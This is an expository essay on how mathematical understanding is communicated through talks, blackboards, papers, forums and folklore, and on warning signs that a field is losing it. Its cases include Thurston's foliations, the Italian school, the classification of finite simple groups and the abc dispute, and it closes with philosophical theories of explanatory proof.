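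A community can understand a proof that no member fully understands, but probably only if at least one member understands part of it. Suppose a thousand mathematicians each checked one line of a proof without knowing what any of the lines were for. Together they could vouch for the theorem, but they could not outline the proof, say why it works, or adapt it to a new problem.

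## Passing understanding to others

The two mathematicians who each understood part of the proof about sums of squares could adapt it to a new problem only by talking to each other. Thurston observed that one specialist can often explain the proof of a major theorem to another in a few minutes, but that explaining it to a roomful of people in the same field takes an hour's talk. The written version is a paper of 15 or 20 pages, which the same people may need hours or even days to read.

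Thurston explains that two people in conversation use much more than formal language. They gesture, draw and make sound effects, and because each can interrupt, they spend their time on whatever is causing trouble. Speakers in front of an audience are more formal and often stick to a plan, and listeners seldom ask the questions that most of them have in mind. An author has to translate ideas into symbols and logic, and readers have to translate them back.

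How quickly one mathematician can explain an idea to another depends on their shared background. In 1980 Thurston explained a proof about three-dimensional spaces at a workshop for mathematicians from several fields. The topologists could grasp some parts in two minutes that would have taken the analysts an hour, and the reverse was true of other parts. Some parts would have taken everyone an hour, because nobody in the audience yet had the concepts for them.

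*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often quote Thurston's essay without its context. He was defending his own way of working, because Jaffe and Quinn had complained that his work on these spaces came with "beautiful but insufficient hints" and no full published proof. His evidence is also mixed. He mailed notes on the subject to about 1,200 people and tried to put his real thoughts into them. Readers called the notes inspiring, but typically added that their seminar had spent three weeks working out the details of one section. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn said Thurston was describing the level of understanding a teacher might want students to have. But experienced researchers needed the same kind of teaching at the 1980 workshop.

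### What people learn at a seminar

*Chalk* (Barany and MacKenzie, 2011) describes a group at a British university that studies partial differential equations. Barany attended its weekly seminar and interviewed its members. Most of the audience wanted to follow the story and main moves of a talk, not to learn the results well enough to use them, which can take years. Some nodded off. Speakers improvised most of what they said, and one claimed to have prepared for "exactly four minutes". Even regular collaborators often had little idea what their partners were doing.

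One speaker compared the seminar to a beehive, where collecting pollen does little for a particular bee but matters to the community. Members learned how people in the field talk, including which assumptions are standard and what objects are called. They also knew where a familiar type of argument would fail if it did, a sense that referees rely on too. Nobody at the seminar taught this as an explicit rule. People seem to acquire it by watching others use it, much as Polanyi's apprentices do, though Barany did not test what anyone had learned.

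The blackboard slows speakers down and lets everyone see the same thing at the same time. Speakers tapped the assumptions at the top of a board, ran a hand down an earlier argument instead of repeating it, and pointed to where an erased statement had been. The few people who took full notes mostly copied what was on the board, so the gestures and much of the speech went unrecorded.

The same mathematicians almost never read a whole paper. They looked for a theorem to cite or a method to reuse, then rewrote the relevant passage to suit their own work. One researcher copied a complicated expression from a published paper onto his office board, filled in a more specific case, and added the questions he would have to answer for the reasoning to hold. He could understand the expression and hope to use it only in that form. Others covered sheets of scrap paper that they rarely looked at again,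 which suggests that writing mattered more than keeping a record.

Barany and MacKenzie conclude that mathematical ideas depend on the materials people use to express them, and that it is misleading to think otherwise. Their observations clearly support a weaker claim, that mathematicians come to understand an idea by writing it out again. But they also watched researchers carry one idea from a paper to a notepad, an email and a hand gesture. Someone who believes that concepts exist independently of these materials could also cite that as evidence.

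### A lecture and a lesson

In *The Materiality of Mathematics*, Greiffenhagen analyses film of a graduate logic lecture in which one proof takes almost 40 minutes. The theorem is that a conclusion can be formally proved from certain premises if and only if it is true whenever they are true.

Before most students arrive, the lecturer writes a lemma with three parts at the far right of two boards. He puts the proof's opening assumption at the top of the left board and its goal at the bottom, so that the students can see the gap they have to fill. He writes the main steps in boxes on the left. He writes the proofs of minor points in large, loose writing in the middle of the right board and wipes them off without comment. Before erasing a main step, he explains that he no longer needs it. Once he has used all three parts of the lemma, he points that out.

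The lecturer is showing the students his plan, in Hamami and Morris's sense, largely without words, through where he writes and what he is willing to erase. Greiffenhagen and Sharrock (2014) observe in *Gestures in the blackboard work of mathematics instruction* that many lecturers copy onto the board, word for word, notes they have already handed out, so the lecture must offer something else, such as pace, comments and pointing. About a dozen mathematicians told Greiffenhagen that they preferred boards to slides, often because the audience can watch the reasoning develop. None of this proves that students learn more this way.

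In supervision, the learner does some of the writing. In the University of Chicago Magazine's *Amie Wilkinson's chalkboard*, the mathematician describes sketching a problem in 40,000 dimensions while a student or collaborator jumps up, amends the calculations and points out difficulties. This lets a supervisor see which parts the student has misunderstood, which is hard for a lecturer facing a silent room. But a supervisor can teach only a few people this way.

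### Writing a proof that shows where it came from

Most people who might use a proof will never meet its author. Morris (2020), in *Motivated proofs*, discusses how the author can help them in writing. She starts from George Pólya's imaginary reader, who can check a step but complains that it "pops up from nowhere".

Here is a complete proof that every odd number is a difference of two squares. Any odd number has the form 2k + 1, and (k + 1)² − k² = 2k + 1.

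A reader can check this in seconds without learning how anyone thought of k + 1 and k. A second version supplies the missing reasoning. We want x and y with x² − y² = 2k + 1. The left side is (x − y)(x + y), and the right side is 1 · (2k + 1), so let us try

x − y = 1 and x + y = 2k + 1.

Adding these gives x = k + 1, and so y = k.

This version contains a guess, and a curious reader may ask when the guess is the only choice. If the odd number is prime, its only factors are 1 and itself, so the two equations have to hold. An odd prime is therefore a difference of two squares of positive whole numbers in exactly one way. The number 15 can also be split as 3 · 5, so it is both 8² − 7² and 4² − 1². The short proof shows neither that primes have only one such form nor that 15 has a second.

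Morris calls a proof motivated if, for every step, a typical reader with a given background can identify what the step is for and where it could reasonably have come from. In the short proof above, the purpose is obvious and only the origin is missing. Sometimes both are missing. Her example is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which for two pairs of numbers is

(ac + bd)² ≤ (a² + b²)(c² + d²).

Assume that a and b are not both 0. Squares are never negative, so for every number t,

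0 ≤ (c − ta)² + (d − tb)² = (c² + d²) − 2t(ac + bd) + t²(a² + b²).

The usual proof now says "let t = (ac + bd)/(a² + b²)". Substituting this gives

0 ≤ (c² + d²) − (ac + bd)²/(a² + b²),

and rearranging gives the theorem. To explain the strange choice of t, Morris would add a remark that we get the most out of an inequality by applying it where its two sides are closest. The right side is a quadratic in t, and this t makes it as small as possible. For a, b, c, d = 1, 2, 3, 4, the right side is 25 when t = 0, 8 when t = 1, and only 0.8 when t = 2.2, the value the proof uses. The reader can reuse the advice on other inequalities.

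How much an author has to explain depends on the reader. Someone who already looks for the point where an inequality is tightest needs no remark, but someone who does not recognise a quadratic in unfamiliar letters needs more than one. As at Thurston's workshop, no single version suits everybody, and extra explanation takes space and effort. Morris presents her definition as a conjecture and does not test it on readers, though the success of self-explanation training gives it some indirect support.

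Textbook authors can choose the clearest of several proofs and arrange a whole subject around good definitions, but they often leave out the reasons for those definitions, as with Möbius's condition on polyhedra. Thurston complains that books also give sample solutions to every type of homework problem, which lets students get by without learning how mathematicians think.

### Working in public

In 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, invited anyone interested to work on a problem together in the comments on his blog. This became the first Polymath project, and it was about strings of the digits 1, 2 and 3. A template such as 1x3x gives the strings 1131, 1232 and 1333 when x takes each value in turn, and mathematicians call such a triple a line. The density Hales–Jewett theorem states that if the strings are long enough, any collection of, say, 1% of them includes a line. Hillel Furstenberg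 and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved it in 1991 with advanced methods, and Gowers hoped for a more elementary proof.

Gowers and Michael Nielsen later reported in *Nature* that 27 people wrote about 800 comments in 37 days, by which time Gowers was confident they had succeeded. The comments preserve the wrong turns and half-formed ideas that a paper would leave out. They also run to about 170,000 words, so anyone who joined late had a lot to read.

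MathOverflow, a website where research mathematicians answer one another's questions, had 16,000 users and 27,000 conversations after about three years. *What does mathoverflow tell us about the production of mathematics?* (Martin and Pease, 2013) analysed 100 of its questions about group theory. Of these, 36 asked whether something was true, 28 described an object or phenomenon and asked what was known about it, and 14 asked for an example. Others asked for a formula (5), a different proof (5), a reference (4), help with something puzzling (3) or the motivation for something (3). Moderators had closed the remaining two.

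Ninety of the questions were successful, 78 with a reasonable answer and 12 with a partial or helpful one. Responses cited the literature in 56% of cases and gave particular groups as examples in 34%. In 37% of the discussions, someone acknowledged an error. People usually offered short pieces of reasoning based on facts they already knew, which others could check easily. They also passed on things that papers seldom include, such as unpublished results, hunches about conjectures and reasons why an approach doesn't work. They rarely developed new concepts.

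Martin and Pease found that 90% of the MathOverflow questions they sampled were answered at least partly. This rate can't be generalized to all mathematical questions, because they studied only one branch of mathematics and suspect that users learn which questions the site can handle. The discussions also assumed roughly PhD-level knowledge of group theory. Still, other people can find the answers later, which they can't do when a mathematician asks a colleague or an AI system in private.

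### Folklore and outsiders

Specialists accept and use some results whose proofs nobody can trace in the literature. *Epistemic Injustice in Mathematics* (Rittberg, Tanswell and Van Bendegem, 2018) calls these "ghost theorems". The reason is often innocent, since writing out a long, routine proof may seem a waste of the author's and readers' time. But fewer people will then have checked the proof, and newcomers can't search for a theorem they have never heard of, so they learn of it only if someone happens to mention it.

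Newcomers can be harmed when they prove an unpublished result and experts dismiss it as already known. The experts may be relying on knowledge they have not published, which Rittberg and colleagues call secret knowledge, or on results they think they could easily work out, which Rittberg and colleagues call possible knowledge. An author cannot reliably check a new theorem against either. Rittberg and colleagues argue that judging originality this way is a source of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people as knowers, because it unfairly stops them from contributing.

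Rittberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with the case of Olivia Caramello, who works in topos theory, a field that connects geometry and logic. Some experts called one of her theorems folklore. André Joyal had believed that it followed directly from known work, but writing out the proof took him a night. He concluded that the theorem was original and not trivial, though another expert later sketched a simpler proof. Joyal's experience shows that an expert can sincerely but wrongly remember having a proof. Rittberg and colleagues had mainly Caramello's side of the dispute and do not judge whether she suffered an injustice.

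Rittberg and colleagues contrast this with Thomas Royen, a retired statistics professor who proved the Gaussian correlation inequality in 2014, after others had tried for decades. Few people noticed at first. Royen had typed the paper in Word, which mathematicians seldom use, and published it in a little-known journal that charged authors and listed him as an editor. Rittberg and colleagues see no injustice in this, because Royen chose to ignore norms he could have followed. Royen said that in Germany people outside the universities count for nothing, and they agree that prestige bias is a problem.

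Specialists also can't check everything that strangers send them. Rittberg argues in *Justified Epistemic Exclusions in Mathematics* that workload can justify excluding "cranks", and sometimes rejecting correct mathematics. That is a reasonable defence of leaving a paper unread, but it does not justify telling an author that a theorem is well known without being able to say where to find a proof. The category theorist Michael Barr suggests publishing folklore so that people can at least cite it.

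### What survives when the people leave

| Channel | What it passes on well | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Private conversation | Pictures, gestures, answers to the listener's own questions | Whatever the listener remembers |
| Supervision | Judgement, through practice and correction | A trained student, who may train others |
| Seminar | A field's vocabulary, and where its arguments tend to fail | A few copied formulas |
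| Blackboard lecture | The structure and pace of a proof | Students' notes, usually without the speech and gestures |
| Lecture notes | Definitions and proofs, sometimes with informal pictures | The text, if someone keeps a copy |
| Paper | An argument that specialists can check and cite | The text, often without the reasons for its steps |
| Textbook | An organised version of settled results | The text, often without the history of its definitions |
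| Online forum | Examples, references, reasons why an approach fails | A searchable record, while someone maintains the site |

Written records last longest, but readers need skills that they mostly learn from other people. Thurston noticed that understanding is also lost, more slowly, in fields that still have members. A community can keep its ideas alive for years even though its papers are much more formal than its thinking. But new members take the papers more literally, and the formal methods gradually replace the other ways of thinking. Younger mathematicians counter this by rediscovering insights for themselves, and a well-chosen term such as "group" makes an insight easier to pass on. Neither helps much if a field stops attracting new members, as some have.

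Thurston went further and wrote that "Mathematics only exists in a living community of mathematicians" (quoted in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics*, 2019). Taken literally, this is too strong. Pierre de Fermat read a 1621 edition of Diophantus's *Arithmetica*, more than a thousand years after Diophantus died, and learned enough from it to start a new period in number theory. But Fermat was an exceptional reader, and he often sent his correspondents results without the methods behind them, so later mathematicians had to work out many of the proofs again.

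## Noticing when a field is losing its understanding

Few forgotten subjects find a reader like Fermat who can revive them, so it is better to notice that a field is in trouble while people who understand it still work in it. This can be hard, because they may be proving their best theorems when the trouble starts.

### Foliations and geometrization

A foliation divides a space into layers that fit together side by side, like the pages of a closed book. Parallel curves running around a doughnut form a foliation of its surface. The surface of a ball has none, because any attempt to cover it with such curves fails at some point. The total V − E + F from Euler's formula explains the difference. It is 0 for a doughnut, as for the picture frame, and 2 for a ball, as for the cube. In the 1970s Thurston proved that, in higher dimensions too, a finite space without a boundary has a foliation whose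 layers are one dimension lower exactly when the corresponding total is 0.

Thurston began working on foliations as a graduate student, when many geometers were interested in them, and he quickly proved several dramatic theorems. Within a couple of years people began to leave the field. Mathematicians advised one another to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Graduate students stopped choosing foliations, and he soon moved on too.

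Thurston blames the field's decline on how he wrote and what he assumed other people wanted, not on a lack of questions. The subject was young and had no standard background, so he used whatever mathematics he happened to know. His papers gave conclusions he had reached after long reflection, with cryptic hints such as that a certain invariant "measures the helical wobble of a foliation". Many readers found the key proofs too hard to learn. He had also assumed that other people wanted answers, but they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and get credit for their own theorems too, and he was leaving them little chance of either. By the early 1990s he thought that few mathematicians understood foliations as well as the specialists of the 1970s had.

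The early sign of decline was the advice students were getting. Anyone counting theorems would have thought the field was thriving. We have only Thurston's account, though, and he also says that mathematicians follow fads, so some might have left anyway.

Thurston worked differently on his next subject, three-dimensional spaces. He conjectured that every such space that is finite and has no boundary can be cut in a standard way into pieces that each have one of eight kinds of geometry. Two or three years later he proved this geometrization conjecture for a large class of spaces, called Haken manifolds. Most topologists then regarded hyperbolic geometry, the most important of the eight kinds, as a side branch of mathematics. So Thurston concentrated on teaching the background, through his mailed notes and talks like those at the 1980 workshop. He explained the details of the proof to the few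 people who were ready for them, and was slow to publish other theorems he could prove.

This left room for others, who found new proofs of his theorem and developed useful concepts. By the time he wrote his essay, many mathematicians were active in the field. He correctly expected that a proof of the full conjecture would not simply extend his own. Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002–03 with a different method, which gradually smooths out a space's curvature. The Poincaré conjecture, a century-old question about three-dimensional spheres, is a special case. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a formal proof of that case in Lean. The formalisers could follow a 2007 book by John Morgan and Gang Tian that sets out both the background and the proof. A field with no active members would be unlikely to have produced such a book.

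The approach had drawbacks. Thurston regretted publishing too little, and admitted that he did not need to compete for credit. A mathematician without a permanent job probably would have to.

### The Italian school of algebraic geometry

Algebraic geometers study shapes defined by polynomial equations. From about 1860, a group of Italian mathematicians specialized in this subject. Their leaders in the early twentieth century, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi, were trying to classify algebraic surfaces. These surfaces have complex numbers as coordinates, so they have four ordinary dimensions and nobody can picture them directly. The Italians still relied on geometric intuition, which often led them to results that algebraists reached only with difficulty. In 1928 Castelnuovo compared this intuition to a faint flame in a dark forest.

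De Toffoli and Fontanari (2023), in *Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics*, follow a dispute over one of the school's central theorems. Each surface has a number q, called its irregularity. Roughly, the theorem is that curves on the surface can vary continuously in exactly q independent ways, if one ignores a standard kind of variation. Enriques published a proof in 1904 and Severi another in 1905. In 1910 Poincaré proved the theorem with methods from analysis, which settled that it was true. But Enriques and Severi still wanted a proof that used only algebraic geometry.

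Mathematicians accepted the first two proofs for about fifteen years. Then, in 1921, Severi pointed out that both relied on an assumption that nobody had proved in general. Severi's former student Beniamino Segre published a new proof in 1938, but it could not be repaired. In 1942 Enriques and Severi each published another proof in the same Swiss journal, and both were wrong. Enriques wrote to Segre in 1945 that one of his earlier proofs was "substantially right, even if it is not rigorously complete". The dispute continued in print after Enriques died in 1946. David Mumford finally gave an algebraic proof in a 1966 book, using Alexander Grothendieck's theory of schemes, a new foundation for algebraic geometry.

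The warning was that proofs of the same theorem kept failing. Each episode on its own looked like healthy self-correction, much like Heawood's discovery of the flaw in Kempe's proof, because the others generally acknowledged a mistake once someone found it.

De Toffoli and Fontanari explain this by distinguishing two standards. A proof is rigorous if it would convince a suitable reader that a formal proof exists. It is acceptable if the specialists of the time approve it. In a field that works well, acceptable proofs are nearly always rigorous, but this had stopped being true in the Italian school. Some of the results the school accepted were false, and others were true but lacked a sound proof. This diagnosis is much easier to make afterwards, and De Toffoli and Fontanari concede that people may be unable to tell at the time whether a field is working well.

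Another condition, which Easwaran calls convertibility, is easier to apply. If someone finds a counterexample to a theorem, mathematicians should be able to trace it through the proof to the step that fails, as Lakatos's pupils do with the picture frame. If nobody can do this, either the counterexample is wrong or the proof is too vague to check. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, knew of a counterexample to one of his own published results for years before he found his mistake, because he had assumed the counterexample was wrong.

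Severi's position made matters worse, because he was founder and president for life of Italy's national institute for advanced mathematics and taught doubtful results as established ones. Enriques was more careful, and his last book warned readers which arguments were weak. Mumford later decided that Enriques had come close to a complete proof but had "no idea at all how to make precise definitions". So Enriques may well have understood the theorem better than anyone who could have refereed his papers, but without precise definitions he couldn't give other people a way to check his insight.

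Mathematicians outside the school repaired the subject, and they were not gentle about it. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1954, André Weil and Pierre Samuel interrupted Severi so often that he could not finish his talk. Younger mathematicians, many of them French, rebuilt the subject's foundations, and Mumford's proof depended on their work.

### The debate over unproved claims

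Jaffe and Quinn (1993) used the Italian school as one of their cautionary tales in *Theoretical mathematics*, which proposed separating speculation from proof. Physicists had begun to supply mathematicians with striking results backed by arguments that mathematicians would not call proofs. Jaffe and Quinn did not object to speculation, and they praised Hilbert's 1900 list of problems, which guided research for decades and made clear that the main credit would go to whoever found a proof.

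Jaffe and Quinn objected to people who announce a speculative result as if it were a theorem. Others then don't know what they can safely build on. Filling the gaps is hard, and whoever does it gets little credit because the result already has someone's name on it. Jaffe and Quinn thought that such claims could leave behind a dead area, where nobody finishes the old work or can get past it. One of their examples was Thurston's geometrization theorem, which they thought had become an obstacle for many researchers. They suggested that authors label speculative work as incomplete, and that "a major share of credit" go to the rigorous work that confirms it.

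The replies filled much of a journal issue. In *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994), Michael Atiyah said that new developments need a more "buccaneering" style in their early stages, while Saunders Mac Lane insisted that mathematics rests on proof. One contributor said that "theoretical mathematics" already existed and was called applied mathematics. There was also a complaint that Jaffe and Quinn wanted to charge a toll on one of the few good bridges between mathematics and physics. The opposition was weaker than the printed replies suggest. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn say that most reactions had been favourable, and that the editor had sought out opposing views, partly from people they had named. They also say that they were criticising only work that its authors wanted to count as mathematics, not physicists who were doing physics.

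Thurston denied that his theorem had been speculation. He had a complete, detailed argument that had survived a great deal of scrutiny from himself and others. He also thought that dividing mathematicians into speculators and provers would worsen their obsession with credit for theorems. He compared a field to a soccer team, where one or two players score but nobody thinks the others have wasted their time.

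Thurston's own career doesn't fit well with Jaffe and Quinn's argument that announcing results without full proofs can kill a field. Mathematicians left the study of foliations after he published proofs of his most important theorems there, while the study of three-dimensional spaces grew even though he was slow to publish. But he spent years explaining the second subject to anyone who asked, unlike someone who announces a result and moves on. The Italian case fits their argument better. Castelnuovo used an unproved principle in 1889 and told his readers so, as Jaffe and Quinn recommend. If Severi had done the same, his students would at least have known which results to be wary of.

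Despite the tone of their exchange, Jaffe and Quinn agree with Thurston that people abandon a subject when it offers them no credit. Jaffe and Quinn would reserve credit for those who complete the proofs, while Thurston would extend it to those who explain the ideas. The theory of foliations seems to have needed people who could explain its ideas, and the Italian school needed people who could complete its proofs.

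### The classification of finite simple groups

A field can be at risk of losing its understanding of a theorem even when hundreds of published papers support it. If only a few people know how the papers fit together, others may be unable to follow the proof.

A finite simple group is a finite group that does not break down into smaller groups. In the magazine Plus, the group theorist Ronald Solomon compares groups to molecules and simple groups to atoms. The 60 rotations of a regular icosahedron form a simple group. The six symmetries of an equilateral triangle do not, because they break down into a group of three turns, counting the one that does nothing, and a group of two that corresponds to which face is up. By the classification theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of three well-understood kinds or is one of 26 exceptions.

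Steingart's *A Group Theory of Group Theory* (2012) describes how more than 100 mathematicians worked for over 30 years on the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. When they declared it complete in 1981, it filled between 300 and 500 articles and between 5,000 and 10,000 pages. They learned the main techniques from one another in person, and the papers were a kind of shorthand for arguments they had already accepted in conversation. They also tolerated "local errors", mistakes they were confident did not threaten the main result.

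That confidence was reasonable in most cases, but one part of the proof was missing. According to Wikipedia's *Classification of finite simple groups*, Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the effort, announced in 1983 that the proof was finished. He had been misinformed about the proof for one family, the quasithin groups. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a 1,221-page proof. By then, mathematicians in other fields had been citing the theorem for two decades.

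Steingart argues that by the 1980s the proof also faced "uninvention". The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used this word in 1995 for the possibility that people would lose the ability to design nuclear weapons once the experienced designers had gone. The classification papers would stay in libraries, but only a shrinking group of specialists knew where they all were, which ones mattered, and how to put them together.

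Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, use the classification of finite simple groups to question the usual standards for proofs. Hardly any individual could work through the whole proof, so it is hard to call the proof transferable in Easwaran's sense. Experts who divided the work would have to take one another's word, which Easwaran's condition was meant to avoid. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell conclude that any good account of the theorem's standing has to be social. If they are right, that standing depends on the specialists staying in touch with one another, so their retirements matter to everyone who cites the theorem.

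The specialists responded with a second-generation proof, which Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon set out to write as a single series of books. The first volume appeared in 1994, two years after Gorenstein's death. According to a University of Warwick page about the project, the new proof will have very few authors, and nobody can realistically check the original. In a joke on the page, a professor tells a doctoral student never to use a result whose proof the student doesn't understand. The professor has no reply when the student answers that the thesis relies on the classification.

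Having few authors should make the proof more coherent, but it also leaves few people who could replace them. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) cites a Lean formalisation of the classification that the company Axiom published in October 2026. The formalisation deals with the fear of another gap and puts the whole argument in one place. But it does not teach anyone the skills that group theorists used to learn from one another, so those can still disappear.

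### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

Group theorists were losing a shared understanding, whereas most number theorists never understood Shinichi Mochizuki's work on the abc conjecture.

Let a and b be whole numbers with no common factor, let c be their sum, and let r be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually r is much larger than c. For 4 + 11 = 15, r is 2 · 3 · 5 · 11 = 330. But for 1 + 8 = 9 it is only 2 · 3 = 6, and for 5 + 27 = 32 it is 2 · 3 · 5 = 30. The conjecture is that, for any fixed power greater than 1, c is larger than r raised to that power in only finitely many cases. With the power 1.1, for example, 6 becomes about 7.2, so 1 + 8 = 9 is still an exception, but 30 becomes about 42, so 5 + 27 = 32 no longer is.

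In 2012 Mochizuki, who works at Kyoto University, posted a proof based on a large theory he had developed, which he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory. Several mathematicians, most of them Japanese, accepted it. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix went to Kyoto to discuss it with him, and concluded that one step, Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, fails. The step depends on comparing objects that Mochizuki treats as separate copies. When Scholze and Stix simplified the argument by identifying the copies, it no longer gave a useful result. Mochizuki replied that the simplification had removed an essential part of the theory, and that they lacked the background to see this.

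A journal published by Mochizuki's own institute printed the papers in 2021. He was the journal's chief editor but took no part in the decision. Publication changed few minds, because it was doubtful that any independent specialist could have refereed them. In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, Mochizuki (2025) still maintains that the theory is well understood, and analyses at length what he regards as his critics' misunderstandings.

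De Toffoli and Fontanari cite the philosopher Andrew Aberdein, who doubts that a proof assistant would settle the dispute. His reason is that someone formalising the argument has to decide what the disputed step says, including whether the copies can be identified, and the two sides disagree about that.

Project LANA has been trying anyway since the autumn of 2023. Its five leading members, according to ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA for Computer-Assisted Verification of IUT* (2026), include a colleague of Mochizuki's and two mathematicians who had led the formalisation of a difficult theorem of Scholze's. They held workshops in four countries before they went public in March 2026. Their interim findings, summarised in ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), came out that July. Many members still find it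 unclear how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it. Mochizuki's papers don't clearly explain why two ways of calculating a volume are "tautologically equivalent", or how one of an algorithm's several possible outputs is matched with the data fixed by its input. The project has suspended judgement because its members can't yet tell whether there is a gap or they haven't understood the theory deeply enough.

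This is some progress, since a group that includes people close to both sides has now put the difficulty in writing. But the project bears out Aberdein's worry, because it has made no decision about the disputed step and is still working to state the remaining questions in a form that someone could translate into Lean.

The abc conjecture may soon be settled another way. On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved it and several other famous conjectures while working closely with the AI system Claude. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reported that by the next day he had released only the statements, in Lean, with a placeholder for each proof. Alpöge said they had mainly been searching for the right definition. Once the proofs are out, number theorists will be able to rely on the conjecture without knowing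 whether Mochizuki's step works. Enriques and Severi were in a similar position after 1910. They knew from Poincaré that their theorem was true, but spent decades more failing to prove it in their own way.

### Warning signs

A healthy field can show any one of these signs for a while, so they are reasons to look more closely.

- Supervisors steer students away from a subject whose leading members are still proving strong theorems. It is worth asking whether the good questions have run out or newcomers simply can't get in.
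- Published proofs of the same theorem keep failing. One failure is normal, but a series suggests that the specialists are accepting arguments they can't properly check.
- Someone has a counterexample to a theorem, and nobody can say which step of the proof it breaks.
- A leading figure states results as proved, and colleagues teach them without having seen a proof they could defend themselves.
- Specialists announce that a long proof is complete when one part exists only as a manuscript or a report that someone has finished it.
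- Many people cite a theorem, but the few who could find and assemble its proof are close to retirement and have trained no successors.
- Capable people from neighbouring fields spend months on a proof and still can't follow one particular step. Thurston's listeners in 1980 were lost too, but within a few years many of them were doing research of their own with his ideas.
- Nearly everyone who accepts a proof has worked with its author or at the same institution.

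## Judging whether a proof explains and a result matters

Enriques and Severi spent decades looking for an algebraic proof of a theorem they already knew to be true. Mathematicians who do this often say they want to know why a theorem holds, and that only some proofs give the reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) describes how Proclus made the same complaint in late antiquity about Euclid's proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. Euclid extends one side of the triangle and uses the angle outside it. Proclus objected that the angles would have the same sum if nobody had extended the side, so the outside angle can't be the reason.

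### Three theories of explanation

Philosophers often test their theories on the formula 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2, which gives 15 for n = 5. One proof uses mathematical induction. The formula is right for n = 1. If it is right for some n, then adding the next number gives

n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2,

which is the formula for n + 1. So it is right for 1, therefore for 2, therefore for 3, and so on. Another proof writes the sum forwards and then backwards underneath, and adds up the columns. For n = 5 this gives

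(1 + 5) + (2 + 4) + (3 + 3) + (4 + 2) + (5 + 1) = 5 · 6 = 30,

which is twice the sum. In general there are n columns, and each adds up to n + 1. Many people find only this second proof explanatory. The induction works only for someone who already has the formula.

In 1978 the philosopher Mark Steiner proposed that an explanatory proof depends on a characterising property, one that sets an object apart from others in the same family. If we replace the object with another member of the family, we should see how the theorem changes or why it fails. The doubled-sum argument depends on the numbers being evenly spaced, so it also works for 3 + 7 + 11 + 15, where every column adds up to 18 and the total is 4 · 18/2 = 36. It fails for 1 + 4 + 9 + 16, where the columns add up to 17, 13, 13 and 17.

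Steiner (1999), in *Sum of the first n positive integers*, applies the theory to Pythagoras's theorem and calls the result "the only mathematical idea I have ever had". Take a right-angled triangle with short sides a and b and long side c. Draw a line from the right angle that meets the long side at right angles. It cuts the triangle into two smaller ones of the same shape, whose long sides are a and b. Triangles of the same shape have areas proportional to the squares of their long sides, so for some number k

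ka² + kb² = kc²,

and dividing by k gives the theorem. Now open the right angle a little wider. Two pieces with the shape of the whole no longer fill it, and the area left over gives the law of cosines, c² = a² + b² − 2ab cos C, where C is the widened angle.

Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, looks at a whole body of knowledge instead of a single proof. In this theory, explaining means deriving as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible, with strict limits on how each pattern can be filled in. Doubling a sum does well by this standard because it also gives the sum of the first n odd numbers, where each column adds up to 2n and the total is n². But induction is also a single pattern, and it covers far more theorems. Kitcher could reply that induction is too loose to count for much, since someone has to supply a new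 formula every time.

According to Lange (2016), in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, a proof explains a theorem if it uses a feature of the problem similar to whatever strikes people about the theorem. Lange's example is another textbook proof of the sum formula, which pairs the first number with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. If n is even, there are n/2 pairs that each add up to n + 1. If n is odd, there are (n − 1)/2 such pairs, and the middle number, (n + 1)/2, has no partner. Both totals simplify to n(n + 1)/2. Only now may a reader wonder why two calculations give the same formula. The doubled sum shows why, because the numbers balance around the midpoint (n + 1)/2 whether n is even or odd.

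Lange has a simpler example that needs only a calculator. Take the three digits in any row, column or diagonal of the keys 1 to 9, and type them forwards and then backwards, as in 123321 or 159951. There are sixteen such numbers, and all of them are divisible by 37. Checking each one proves this but makes it look like a coincidence. However, the three digits are always evenly spaced, so we can call them a, a + d and a + 2d. The number is then

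111,111a + 12,210d = 37 · (3,003a + 330d).

This argument treats all sixteen numbers alike. Lange says it explains the result because what struck us was that they all had something in common.

In other theorems the striking feature is a symmetry. If a polynomial equation has real coefficients, any solutions that aren't real come in pairs, such as 2 + 3i and 2 − 3i for x² − 4x + 13 = 0. One can prove this by working through the algebra. Lange prefers to point out that swapping i for −i leaves the equation unchanged, so the swap must turn solutions into solutions. The same swap explains why the conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates.

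### Proofs the theories misjudge

Hafner and Mancosu (2005), in *The Varieties of Mathematical Explanation*, tested Steiner's theory on a proof whose author had offered it as an explanation. Ernst Kummer's test, from 1835, helps decide whether an infinite series a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … of positive numbers has a finite total. Choose any positive numbers B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on. If

Bₙ · aₙ/aₙ₊₁ − Bₙ₊₁

approaches a limit greater than 0, the total is finite. For 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, setting every Bₙ to 1 gives a limit of 0, which settles nothing. Setting Bₙ = n gives 1 + 1/n, which approaches 1, so the total is finite. It is odd that any B's will do, because similar tests need numbers that come from a series already known to converge or diverge.

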